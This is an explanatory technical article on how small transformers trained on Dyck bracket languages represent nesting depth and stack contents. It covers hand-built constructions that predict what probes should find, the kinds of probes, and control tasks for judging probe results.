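# Probing trained transformers for nesting depth and stack contents

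## What must a model know to continue a string of nested brackets?

Dyck languages, named after the German mathematician Walther von Dyck, are sets of correctly nested bracket strings. Computer scientists treat them as the simplest case of hierarchical structure, in which one unit sits inside another, as a clause sits inside a sentence. Researchers train a small transformer, the neural network architecture behind most current language models, to continue bracket strings. They then search the vectors of numbers it computes for the information needed to continue a string correctly, chiefly the current nesting depth and which open bracket must be closed next. This information follows from the rules of the language alone, so it can be worked out before looking inside a network.

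### Depth, stack and stack top

Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested strings over k types of brackets, where every closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The string `[()]` belongs to Dyck-2, but `([)]` does not, because the `)` appears while the `[` is still open. A small grammar generates the language. It starts from a symbol X and replaces each X with either nothing or "opener of type i, X, closer of type i, X", where i is any of the k types, until no X remains.

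The depth at a position is the number of brackets opened and not yet closed after reading it:

depth(t) = openers among the first t tokens − closers among the first t tokens

To check a string, a program needs more than the nesting depth. It keeps a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. The program adds each opening bracket to the end of the list. At each closing bracket, it removes the last entry and checks that the two types match. The string is correct if every check passes and the list is empty at the end. At any position, the stack holds the unclosed brackets in order, and its length is the depth. The last entry, called the stack top, must be closed next.

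The string `( [ ] { ( ) } )` uses three types of bracket and reaches depth 3. The last column of the table lists the tokens that may come next if the language forbids deeper nesting.

| Position | Token | Depth | Stack, oldest first | Stack top | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` | any opener, `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | `( [` | `[` | any opener, `]` |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | `(` | `(` | any opener, `)` |
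| 4 | `{` | 2 | `( {` | `{` | any opener, `}` |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | `( { (` | `(` | `)` only |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | `( {` | `{` | any opener, `}` |
| 7 | `}` | 1 | `(` | `(` | any opener, `)` |
| 8 | `)` | 0 | empty | none | any opener, end of string |

Nesting depth is the number of open brackets, while the stack also records their types and order. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of the prefixes `([` and `[(`, which have the same depth but different stacks. A network could represent the depth at every position exactly and still be unable to choose between `]` and `)`.

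Plain Dyck-k sets no limit on nesting, so a program that checks it may need an unboundedly long list. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the variant that most later work uses. This variant, Dyck-(k, m), is Dyck-k restricted to strings whose depth never exceeds m (some authors write the bound as D). The bound reflects human sentences, which rarely place clauses in the middle of one another more than three levels deep, although words that depend on each other may stand far apart. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Laws the lawmaker writes and revises pass", where the last word has to agree with the first. The bound also makes the number of possible stacks finite, though it can still be very large. Dyck-(20, 10), the baseline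 language of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), has 20¹⁰ different stacks of full height, about ten trillion.

### Which tokens may come next

Models learn these languages by training to predict the next token. A token is one unit of the model's input, here a single bracket. Given the first t tokens of a correct string, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for position t + 1. At every position of many thousands of strings, the training procedure compares these scores with a target and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error.

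Models are trained on one of two targets. The first is the full set of legal next tokens, given as a vector with a 1 for each legal token and a 0 for each illegal one. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) use this target in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, and count a string as correct only if the model predicts the whole set correctly at every position. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, and Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, adopt the same target. The second target, the usual one for language models, is the actual next token. A model trained this way is never given the legal set, but its best possible prediction implies it. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen,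 Liu and colleagues (2023) generate strings in which the next bracket is an opener with probability q, except at depth 0 and at the maximum depth. Between those depths, the ideal prediction gives each of the k openers a probability of q/k and the one legal closer 1 − q. At depth 0 all the probability goes to openers, and at the maximum depth all of it goes to the closer.

No model can predict which opener a random generator will pick. Researchers who use the second kind of target therefore tend to score the closers, which have a right answer. Sharma and colleagues count only closers whose opener is at least ten positions back, and call this measure long-distance accuracy.

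The set of legal next symbols depends on different information in different languages. In Dyck-1, which has one bracket type and no depth limit, an opener is always legal, a closer is legal whenever a bracket is open, and the string may end when none is. The only relevant fact about the prefix is therefore whether its depth is zero. A model that recorded only this fact at each position would predict Dyck-1 perfectly, even if its vectors didn't distinguish a depth of 2 from a depth of 7. It would still have to count, or do something equivalent, to determine whether the depth is zero.

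With one bracket type and a maximum depth m, a model must know whether the depth is zero and whether it has reached m, where openers become illegal. With more types, it must also know the type of the stack top. Wen and colleagues point out that at most one closer is legal at any position, and the type of the stack top determines which. The legal next symbols in Dyck-(k, m) therefore depend only on the type of the stack top and on whether the depth is zero, m, or in between.

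When m is at least 2, there is one set of legal next tokens at depth zero, k sets shared by depths 1 to m − 1 (all openers plus one closer) and k more at depth m (one closer alone), for a total of 2k + 1. Dyck-(20, 10) therefore has 41 sets, compared with about ten trillion possible full stacks.

A second family of languages drops the requirement that brackets of different types nest inside each other. Shuffle-k interleaves k single-type bracket strings, each of which must balance separately. The string `([)]` is illegal in Dyck-2 but legal in Shuffle-2, because the round brackets balance and so do the square ones. `])[(` is illegal in both. A model can continue a Shuffle-k string using one counter per type, which goes up by one at each opener of that type and down by one at each closer. A closer is legal exactly when the counter for its type is above zero, and the string may end when every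 counter is zero. The order in which different types opened doesn't matter, so Shuffle-2 permits the same four tokens after `([` as after `[(`, whereas Dyck-2 permits a different closer in each case.

Counter languages are those that can be checked with counters alone. Dyck-1, which is identical to Shuffle-1, is one of them. Tiwari and colleagues describe Shuffle-k as a system of k stacks, one per bracket type, and refer to stack representations in the network. This description is accurate, but each stack holds copies of a single symbol, so the only information it contains is its length. Results on Shuffle-k are therefore evidence about counting and cannot settle whether a network keeps an ordered list of mixed brackets. That question requires Dyck-k with k of at least 2.

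### The parts of a transformer

The transformers in these studies have the same parts as large language models but are tiny by current standards. Sharma and colleagues use two layers and vectors of 16 to 64 numbers, and the largest model they train on Dyck-(20, 10) has 135,424 weights. Tiwari and colleagues use a single layer.

The network first looks up a learned vector for each token and adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the string. The sum is the first state of the residual stream, the vector kept at each position. Every layer adds its output to this vector rather than replacing it, so each layer's output remains available to later layers unless something cancels it.

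Each layer has two components, and the first of them is attention, which moves information between positions. From the residual vector xᵢ at position i, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying xᵢ with three learned matrices. It then scores every position j up to and including i by taking the dot product of the query at i with the key at j. (A mask rules out later positions, which contain the answer.) A function called the softmax converts the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output at position i is the sum of the value vectors under these weights:

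output(i) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · value(j), with the sum over j ≤ i

Each head performs one such computation, and a layer can run several heads in parallel. When one weight is close to 1, the head in effect copies the value vector from a single earlier position. When all the weights are equal, it averages the value vectors over the prefix. At position 6 of the worked string, after `( [ ] { ( )`, the top of the stack is the `{` at position 4. If a head at position 6 puts almost all its weight on position 4, the value vector from that position can supply the type "curly", which the network needs to give `}` a high score.

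The second component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The MLP can turn quantities that attention has gathered into a more useful form, for instance by testing whether a number is above zero. Most transformers also rescale the vectors at one or more points in each layer, which is called layer normalisation.

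After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual vector at each position into one score per token. When the target is the actual next token, a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. When the target is the set of legal next tokens, the network maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the token is legal.

A transformer needs position vectors to handle bounded depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider a network without them, given a run of identical openers. Every position starts with the same token vector, and attention only takes weighted averages of these identical vectors, so the output is the same at every position, however many layers there are. This does no harm in Dyck-1, where the correct prediction is also the same at every position. In Dyck-(1, m) with m above 1, however, another opener is legal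 after the first one and illegal after the m-th, but the network gives the same output at both positions.

### What the network can leave out

A model can predict the next token perfectly without storing the whole stack in a vector at every position. For example, the stacks for `( {` and `[ {` differ at the bottom, but both prefixes can be followed by `}` or, if the depth limit is above 2, by any opener. The bottom bracket affects the prediction only after a `}` has closed the bracket above it.

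A recurrent network reads a string one token at a time and carries forward a single memory vector, with no access to earlier tokens, so that vector must already contain any information about the stack that later predictions depend on. Hewitt and colleagues prove that the memory must take a different value for each of the kᵐ possible full stacks. If two stacks shared a value, the network would make the same predictions for both after any further input, even though some sequence of closing brackets is legal for only one of them. A memory of d numbers with p bits each can take 2ᵈᵖ values, so d·p must be at least m·log₂ k. For Dyck-(20, 10) this is about 43 bits, whereas distinguishing the 41 possible sets of legal next tokens takes fewer than 6.

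A transformer does not have to store the whole stack at each position, because attention gives each position access to the vectors of all earlier ones. After a `}`, the network can look back to find whether a `(` or a `[` must be closed next. Yao and colleagues hand-built a two-layer transformer that predicts Dyck-(k, m), the language of k bracket types nested at most m deep. The number of values it uses per position grows only with log k and does not depend on m. It finds the top of the stack by first computing the depth of every position. However, each value needs more bits as strings grow longer, and the running time grows with the square of the string's length, while a recurrent network's grows linearly.

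A trained transformer may still store more than it needs. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen variable, such as depth, from a network's internal vectors. Bracket languages suit probing because a short program can compute the true value of every hidden variable at every position, which provides exact labels for training and evaluating the probe.

Jiang used probes to test how much the information in a transformer's vectors depends on its training target. Two groups of four-layer transformers received the same Dyck-2 strings. One group learned to output the type of the stack top and the other to output the depth. Jiang then probed both for the type of the stack top, at positions chosen so that bracket counts didn't reveal the answer and guessing would score 50%. After the third layer, the probe was right 96% of the time in the first group, with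 a fair amount of variation between training runs. It was right 54% of the time in the second group, barely above chance, where the task didn't require the type.

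## What do hand-built transformers store at each position?

The weights of a hand-built transformer come from a proof or a program instead of from training, so anyone can list what its vectors contain after each component. Most designers of these networks want to prove that a transformer of a certain size can handle a bracket language, and they don't claim that training would arrive at the same weights. Their designs are still useful for probing because each one predicts exactly which component adds a given variable in a trained network that works the same way.

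The two-layer network of Yao and colleagues, which predicts the next token in Dyck-(k, m), is the usual point of comparison. At each position, the residual stream starts with the bracket's type as a binary code of about log₂ k bits, a bit that is 1 for openers and 0 for closers, the position i divided by the string length n, and two empty slots for the depth.

### Depth divided by position

One head in the first layer gathers the depth. All its queries and keys equal 1, so position i gives the same attention weight, 1/i, to itself and to every position before it. The value is +1 at an opener and −1 at a closer. The weighted sum is therefore the depth d divided by i:

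output(i) = d/i

The table shows this calculation for the string `( [ ] { ( ) } )`, along with the results of the later steps. The angles are based on a maximum depth m of 4.

| Position | Token | Depth d | d/i | Depth angle | Second layer attends to | Type copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | 11° | position 1 | round |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 1 | 27° | position 2 | square |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 1/3 | 11° | position 1 | round |
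| 4 | `{` | 2 | 1/2 | 27° | position 4 | curly |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | 3/5 | 45° | position 5 | round |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | 1/3 | 27° | position 4 | curly |
| 7 | `}` | 1 | 1/7 | 11° | position 1 | round |
| 8 | `)` | 0 | 0 | 0° | start token | none |

The ratio is 1/3 at position 3, where the depth is 1, and again at position 6, where the depth is 2. A probe that receives only the ratio gets the same input at both positions, so it must get at least one of them wrong, however flexible it is. Positions 1 and 2 also have the same ratio, because the ratio is 1 throughout any run of openers at the start of a string. More generally, writing a prefix twice doubles both its depth and its length, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Such a probe would still beat guessing, since a ratio of zero always means depth zero and larger ratios tend to go with greater depths.

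This numbering leaves out the start token, which marks the beginning of the string. Yao and colleagues count it as a position, so their ratio is d/(i + 1). Collisions still occur, but at different positions. For example, the ratio is 1/2 both at position 1 with depth 1 and at position 5 with depth 3.

With a single bracket type and no depth limit, a network needs only d/i, the ratio of depth to position, to recognize balanced strings (Dyck-1). *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of techniques for writing algorithms into transformer weights, describes a two-layer network that does this, building on work by Bhattamishra and colleagues. The first layer computes d/i, and its MLP outputs a positive number wherever the ratio is negative, meaning that some closer had no opener. The second layer averages these error signals over the string. A string is balanced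 if both the average error and the ratio are zero at the last position. The network uses only the sign of the ratio, so it never computes the depth itself. However, the smallest positive ratio at position i is 1/i, so a fixed threshold for "above zero" works only up to some maximum length.

### What a linear probe needs besides the ratio

The rest of the residual stream could help a probe at this stage. Most probing studies begin with linear probes, which score each candidate depth by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and adding a constant, then predict the depth with the highest score.

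Adding the position code i/n is not enough for a linear probe to recover depth, because depth is n times the product of i/n and d/i, and a weighted sum can't multiply two of its inputs. If a linear probe gives the same answer for several vectors, it also gives that answer for any weighted average of them. For an opener at depth 1 at positions 1, 3 and 9, the pairs (d/i, i) are (1, 1), (1/3, 3) and (1/9, 9). Their average with weights of about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28 is (1/2, 4), which is the pair for an opener at depth 2 at position 4. A probe that gets the first three right must therefore get the fourth wrong.

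The reciprocal 1/i changes the result. Give each candidate depth t the score

score(t) = 2t · (d/i) − t² · (1/i) = (d² − (d − t)²)/i

The probe's score for depth t at position i is a weighted sum of d/i and 1/i, and it is highest when t equals the true depth d. At position 6, the scores for depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, so the probe correctly picks 2. The correct depth's score is only 1/i higher than the next best, so the reading becomes more fragile as the string gets longer.

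Yao and colleagues need 1/i for their next step and assume that the vector contains it, adding that an extra head or position code could supply it. A linear probe applied after first-layer attention should therefore fail if the network holds the ratio without 1/i, but can succeed if it holds both.

### From the ratio to a depth code

The second layer has to match positions of equal depth, so the divisor i must be removed. The first layer's MLP starts by computing two numbers, d/i and (m + 2 − d)/i, which are both weighted sums of d/i and 1/i. Because they share the divisor i, their ratio depends only on the depth. In the worked string, they are 2/4 and 4/4 at position 4 and 2/6 and 4/6 at position 6, so the second is twice the first at both positions.

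Layer normalisation then rescales the pair to a fixed length, which removes i altogether. (It also subtracts the mean, so the network includes a negated copy of each number to keep the mean at zero.) What remains is a point on a circle:

(cos θ, sin θ), with θ = arctan(d/(m + 2 − d))

When the maximum depth m is 4, depths 0 to 4 lie at angles of about 0, 11, 27, 45 and 63 degrees. Two numbers are enough to store the depth for any m, but the points get closer together as m grows.

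Wen and colleagues compare this arc with two other encodings of the same information. In their experiments, they skip the first layer and feed the second one a code for the token and its depth. (A token is one of the 2k brackets, so `(` and `)` count separately.) The first alternative is a joint one-hot code, a vector with one slot for every combination of token and depth, holding a 1 in the slot that applies and 0 elsewhere. The second concatenates separate one-hot codes for the token and the depth. The arc encoding keeps the one-hot code for the token but writes the depth as a point on the arc. For Dyck-(2, 4), the language they train on, the joint, separate and arc encodings take 16, 8 and 6 numbers.

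A linear probe can read depth from all three. With separate codes it reads one slot per depth, and with the joint code it adds up the slots that share a depth. In both cases the correct depth scores 1 and every other depth scores 0. On the arc, the probe can use the point for depth t as its weights for that depth. The score is then

cos θₜ · cos θ + sin θₜ · sin θ = cos(θ − θₜ)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two angles agree. A neighbouring depth scores almost as well, though. For m = 4, the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival is about 0.02 at depth 0 and 0.05 at depth 4, compared with 1 for the one-hot codes. For m = 10, it is about 0.004 at depth 0. A probe can make up for this by using larger weights, but small disturbances in the vector will then cause errors.

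A probe would also make different errors on each code. With a one-hot code, it should be no more likely to confuse depth 1 with depth 2 than with depth 4. On the arc, noise makes it mistake a depth for a neighbouring one. The points are closest together at the shallow end, so depths 0 and 1 should be the easiest pair to confuse.

### Finding the stack top

The second layer of the network that Yao and colleagues built has one head that matches depths. The score that position i gives to an earlier position j, or to itself, is

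score(i, j) = 20m² · cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + j/n + 2 · (1 if j is an opener, else 0)

The factor 20m² makes any difference in depth outweigh the other two terms. Among positions of equal depth, the opener term outweighs the position term, which is at most 1. Among openers of equal depth, the latest one scores highest.

The most recent opener at the current depth is always the top of the stack. If a closer had already closed it, the depth would have dropped below its current value. Only another opener at the same depth could have brought it back up, and that opener would then be the most recent one.

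At position 6 of the worked string, with m = 4 and n = 8, the two openers at depth 2 are the `[` at position 2, which scores 322.25, and the `{` at position 4, which scores 322.5. Position 6 itself is also at depth 2, but it holds a closer and scores 320.75. Every other position scores below 311. The head therefore copies the vector from position 4, which supplies the type "curly".

With a lead of only 0.25, an ordinary softmax would put about 51% of the weight on position 4 and 40% on position 2. Yao and colleagues describe the head as using hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score. For their other construction, they note that a softmax can imitate hard attention if the network multiplies the scores by a large enough factor, which must grow with the length of the string.

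After this step, the residual stream at position 6 holds a full copy of the vector from position 4, including the opener's type, position and depth code. The second MLP uses the depth to determine whether openers are legal and the copied type to select the legal closer.

At closing brackets, a probe for the type of the stack top should therefore succeed only after second-layer attention. An opening bracket is its own stack top, so its type is in the vector from the start, and a probe tested on all positions would score well on the first layer just by reading the types of opening brackets.

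The stack at position 6 is `( {`, and the network never copies the `(`, whose type and depth stay at position 1. Another head could fetch them by querying for depth d − 1, but the next token doesn't depend on them. The whole stack is stored only as unclosed opening brackets spread across the string, each labelled with its depth.

### Cancelling matched pairs

Yao and colleagues also built a network with m + 1 layers that never computes depth. It decides whether a complete string is legal by cancelling matched pairs from the inside out. Besides the bracket's type, its openness bit and its position code, each position holds two bits that start at 0. One records whether the network has matched the bracket, and the other records whether it has found a closer or opener of the wrong type for that bracket.

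In each of the first m layers, two hard-attention heads fetch the nearest unmatched bracket to the left and to the right. The MLP compares an opener with the bracket on its right and a closer with the one on its left. If the two are an opener and a closer, the MLP sets the matched bit when their types agree and the error bit when they differ. The last layer checks whether any position has an error or remains unmatched.

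In `( [ ] { ( ) } )`, the first layer matches position 2 with 3 and position 5 with 6. The second layer skips these matched brackets and pairs position 4 with 7, and the third pairs position 1 with 8. The `[` at position 2 and the `{` at position 4 are both at depth 2, but they are matched in different layers because the `{` has another pair inside it. The layer in which a bracket's bit changes therefore depends on how much nesting the bracket contains and doesn't give its depth.

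The stack top does pass through this network briefly. In the second layer, the left-hand head at position 6 fetches the vector from position 4, because position 5 is already matched. The MLP uses this vector to update the two bits and then discards it. A probe could therefore find the type in the attention output but not in the layer's output.

*The Transformer Cookbook* contains a version for one bracket type and a maximum depth of 2, which uses an "active bit" that is 1 until a bracket is matched. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) rewrites that version using a fixed set of standard components in order to verify it. Both versions accept a string only if the bit is 0 at every position. The design is unsuitable as a model of the trained networks in most probing studies because one of its heads attends to later positions, while those networks predict the next token and can only attend to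 earlier ones.

### Counting without position codes

The constructions so far that compute depth or cancel pairs across a distance depend on a position code such as i/n. Hayakawa and Sato (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, build a three-layer network that needs no such code. It predicts the next token of Dyck-k, with no limit on depth, using only a start token and the mask that hides later positions. As in the two-layer network, the number of values it needs per position grows with log k.

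Its first layer computes the position. Every position gives the start token a constant attention score a and every other token a score of 0. After the softmax, the start token has weight eᵃ/(eᵃ + i) and the i brackets share the rest equally. The start token's weight shrinks as the prefix grows, so it encodes the number of brackets so far. The MLP and layer normalisation convert this weight into a point on an arc at angle arctan(i/eᵃ).

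The second layer repeats the same attention with values of +1 for openers, −1 for closers and 0 for the start token, which gives the ratio d/(eᵃ + i). A separate slot stores the start token's weight, eᵃ/(eᵃ + i). Together they serve the same purpose as d/i and 1/i. With a = 0, the ratio is 1/2 at both positions 1 and 5 of the worked string, but the start token's weight is 1/2 at position 1 and 1/6 at position 5. A linear probe could read depth from these two numbers before the MLP is applied.

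Normalising the pair gives a depth arc as before, but with a different angle:

θ = arctan(d/eᵃ)

The formula uses eᵃ instead of the maximum depth m to set the scale, so the points crowd together at large depths. With a = 0, depths 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie at about 45, 63, 72 and 76 degrees, and depths 10 and 11 are only half a degree apart. Noise should make a probe confuse large depths with one another here, whereas on the bounded arc of Yao and colleagues the probe should confuse depths 0 and 1 first. Hayakawa and Sato assume exact real numbers and say it is unclear whether finite-precision arithmetic could carry out the same operations.

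The third layer matches depths and fetches the type of the only legal closing bracket, or a vector of zeros if no bracket is open. This again stores only the top of the stack.

For Shuffle-k, where each bracket type balances separately, storing one type at each position isn't enough. Hayakawa and Sato prove that the number of values per position, w, must grow at least as fast as k/log k. Any subset of the k types can be open at once, so there are 2ᵏ possible sets of legal closing brackets. The final layer must distinguish these sets with k linear thresholds, which can divide a w-dimensional space into only about kʷ regions. A network that predicts Shuffle-k must therefore hold information about all the counters at every position.

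Hayakawa and Sato also trained networks on Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 tokens. Networks with position codes were more accurate at the training lengths, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings, while networks without position codes lost only a little accuracy on strings of 700 to 840 tokens. Leaving out the start token made no noticeable difference. Training can therefore find a solution without position codes, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether it is the one in the proof.

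### Compiled programs

A compiler can also produce the weights. RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" sets which positions attend to which, "aggregate" averages values over the selected positions, and element-wise operations transform each position separately, as an MLP does. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, turns programs of this kind into transformer weights. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, storing a variable with a fixed set of values as a one-hot code and a numerical variable as a single number.

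What a compiled network stores thus depends on how the programmer wrote the program. A program that averages +1 and −1 over the prefix stores the ratio of depth to position, d/i, in a single slot, so different depths can share the same value, as before. A program that then computes the depth as a categorical variable stores a one-hot code, which is the easiest kind for a linear probe to read. A programmer could also add a variable for each level of the stack.

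*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) works in the other direction, from trained weights to a program. One of its networks has one layer and one head, and was trained on a language with one bracket type and a maximum depth of 2. The recovered program selects earlier tokens, averages them, and applies an element-wise operation to the average. It has no variable for depth, but its accuracy on the task and its agreement with the original network are both 1.00.

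The selection step gives openers and closers unequal weights, but this alone can't separate the depths. For example, `()(` has depth 1 and `(()()(` has depth 2, but two thirds of the brackets in each string are openers, so any fixed pair of weights gives them the same mix. The program presumably relies on the start token, whose share of the average falls as the prefix grows, as it does in the design by Hayakawa and Sato. If so, depth is present only implicitly, in the proportions of openers, closers and the start token.

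### Predictions for probes

For each construction, the table lists what a probe should find in a trained network that works the same way. "Attention 1" and "MLP 1" are the two components of the first layer, and the stack-top column refers to positions that hold a closer.

| Construction | Variables stored, and after which component | Can a linear probe read depth? | Can a linear probe read the stack top's type? | Whole stack at one position? |
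|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, Dyck-(k, m) (Yao and colleagues) | d/i after attention 1; depth arc after MLP 1; copy of the stack top after attention 2 | Not from d/i alone; yes after MLP 1, with small margins, smallest at depth 0 | Yes, from attention 2 onwards | No |
| m + 1 layers, Dyck-(k, m) (Yao and colleagues) | Matched bit and error bit, updated by the MLP in each of the first m layers | No | Not from the vectors passed between layers; at times from attention outputs | No |
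| Running balance, Dyck-1 (Yang and colleagues) | d/i after attention 1; error signal after MLP 1; average error after attention 2 | Only whether it is zero, up to a fixed length | Only one type exists | No, only the ratio |
| Three layers, Dyck-k, no position code (Hayakawa and Sato) | Position arc after MLP 1; d/(eᵃ + i) and the start token's weight after attention 2; depth arc after MLP 2; type of the legal closer after attention 3 | Yes, from attention 2 onwards; on the arc, margins shrink with depth | Yes, from attention 3 onwards | No |
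| Compiled program (Tracr) | Each program variable, after the component that computes it | Yes, if the program computes depth as a category | Yes, if the program computes it | Only if the programmer adds it |

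## How does a probe work, and which scores mean something?

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs it on many bracket strings and saves the vector h at every position of one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the strings to predict each position's label, such as its depth, from h, and scores it on the rest.

A probe can score high because the network computed the depth, because the probe itself worked out the depth from other information in the vector, or because the depth was easy to guess.

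### Four kinds of probe

A linear classifier gives every possible depth a score:

f(h) = W·h + b

The matrix W has one row per depth and b has one constant per depth. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training lowers the cross-entropy, which adds up a penalty over all training positions:

loss = −Σ log( exp f(h)_c / Σⱼ exp f(h)ⱼ ), where c is the true depth

If the probe gives depths 0, 1 and 2 scores of 0, 2 and 1, respectively, and the true depth is 1, the true depth has a probability of 0.67 and the penalty is 0.41. Singh and Jiang both use this probe. Jiang fits one classifier per layer and shares it across all positions in the string.

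Ridge regression predicts depth as a number instead of a category:

d̂ = w·h + b, minimising Σ (d − d̂)² + α‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights, and Sharma and colleagues set α to 1. A regression works only if depth rises in roughly equal steps along a single direction w, while a classifier can learn a separate direction for each depth. But a classifier can predict only depths that occurred in its training data. A regression can return any number, so a researcher can train it on shallow strings and test it on deep ones.

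An MLP classifier puts one or more hidden layers between the vector and the scores:

f(h) = W₂·g(W₁·h), where g sets negative numbers to zero

Tiwari and colleagues try probes ranging from a linear classifier to a six-layer network with 128 hidden units per layer. For Shuffle-k, they train k probes, one for the depth of each bracket type.

The structural probe works on pairs of positions. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed it for English sentences, where a parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. They look for a matrix B that makes the squared distance between two transformed vectors equal to the number of steps between the two words in the tree:

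tree distance(i, j) ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to shrink the gap between the two sides, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence. A companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives a version for depth, in which ‖Bh‖² should equal the word's depth in the tree. It also reports that the squared length worked considerably better than the unsquared length.

Squared distances between points can match some tree distances that plain distances can't. In a tree with one centre and three neighbours, each neighbour is one step from the centre and two steps from the other neighbours. If the centre is at the origin and the neighbours are one unit away along three perpendicular axes, the squared distance between any two neighbours is 1 + 1 = 2 by Pythagoras, which is the tree distance. With plain distances, if two neighbours are 2 apart and each is 1 from the centre, the centre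 must be their midpoint. It can't be the midpoint of all three pairs unless some of the neighbours coincide.

Sharma and colleagues fit the unsquared length ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ to the tree distance between brackets, where B maps each vector to 32 numbers. Some of the error in their distance scores may therefore come from the form of the probe.

### Why a stronger probe proves less

A linear probe can't recover depth from the ratio d/i and the position i/n, because it can't multiply them. An MLP can approximate the multiplication over the range of values in its training data, so it may read the depth almost perfectly from a layer where the network hasn't computed it.

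Even if a network only copied the whole prefix into the vector at each position, a large enough MLP probe could learn to count the brackets itself. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors lose no information about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

A flexible probe can also memorise. Because of the mask, the vector at position t depends only on the first t tokens, and with one bracket type there are only 525 legal prefixes of 1 to 10 brackets. Tiwari and colleagues train their probes on 8,000 strings of 2 to 50 tokens, which probably include most of these prefixes. An MLP could memorise the depth of each one and then be tested on the same vectors.

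Splitting the data by string doesn't remove this overlap, because different strings can begin the same way, but it prevents the worse overlap of having positions from the same string in both the training and test sets. Jiang assigns whole strings to one set or the other before separating them into positions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, take the same precaution with the reasoning text of larger models, because the vectors within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

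Simple probes have the opposite weakness. They can miss information that the network uses if no weighted sum can extract it. In a test on English parse trees by Hewitt and Liang, an MLP identified which word each word depends on with 92.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. Comparing a simple probe with a flexible one can therefore indicate how much the simple one misses. Jiang made this comparison for depth in Dyck-2 and found that the MLP scored less than one percentage point higher at the transformer's first layer, so the linear probe missed little there.

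### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word one of 45 labels such as noun or verb. They probed the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "chef" might always be tagged as an adverb. The random tags carry no grammar, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

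| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, did not reliably do so. This matters for the probes of Tiwari and colleagues, whose MLPs rely on dropout and have 128 hidden units per layer.

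*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method, arguing that random tags make a task quite unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always gets the same tag, so the best possible model is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags.

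Control tasks in the style of Hewitt and Liang are a problem for brackets because the vocabulary is so small. With one bracket type, the control task might label every `(` as depth 3 and every `)` as depth 0. Any probe that can tell which bracket stands at a position would then score 100%, so selectivity, which is accuracy on the real depths minus accuracy on the control task, would be zero or negative whatever the network had stored. Even Dyck-20 has only 40 brackets, which is still a short list for a probe to memorise.

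The bracket studies use a different control. Tiwari and colleagues randomise the depth labels over the same set of vectors, so two occurrences of `(` can get different labels. Singh trains a control probe on randomly perturbed labels and scores it against the true ones. Hewitt and Liang distinguish these designs from their own. Their random labels follow a rule that a probe can learn, while labels drawn afresh for each example follow none. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task simply as random labels assigned to inputs, which fits both designs.

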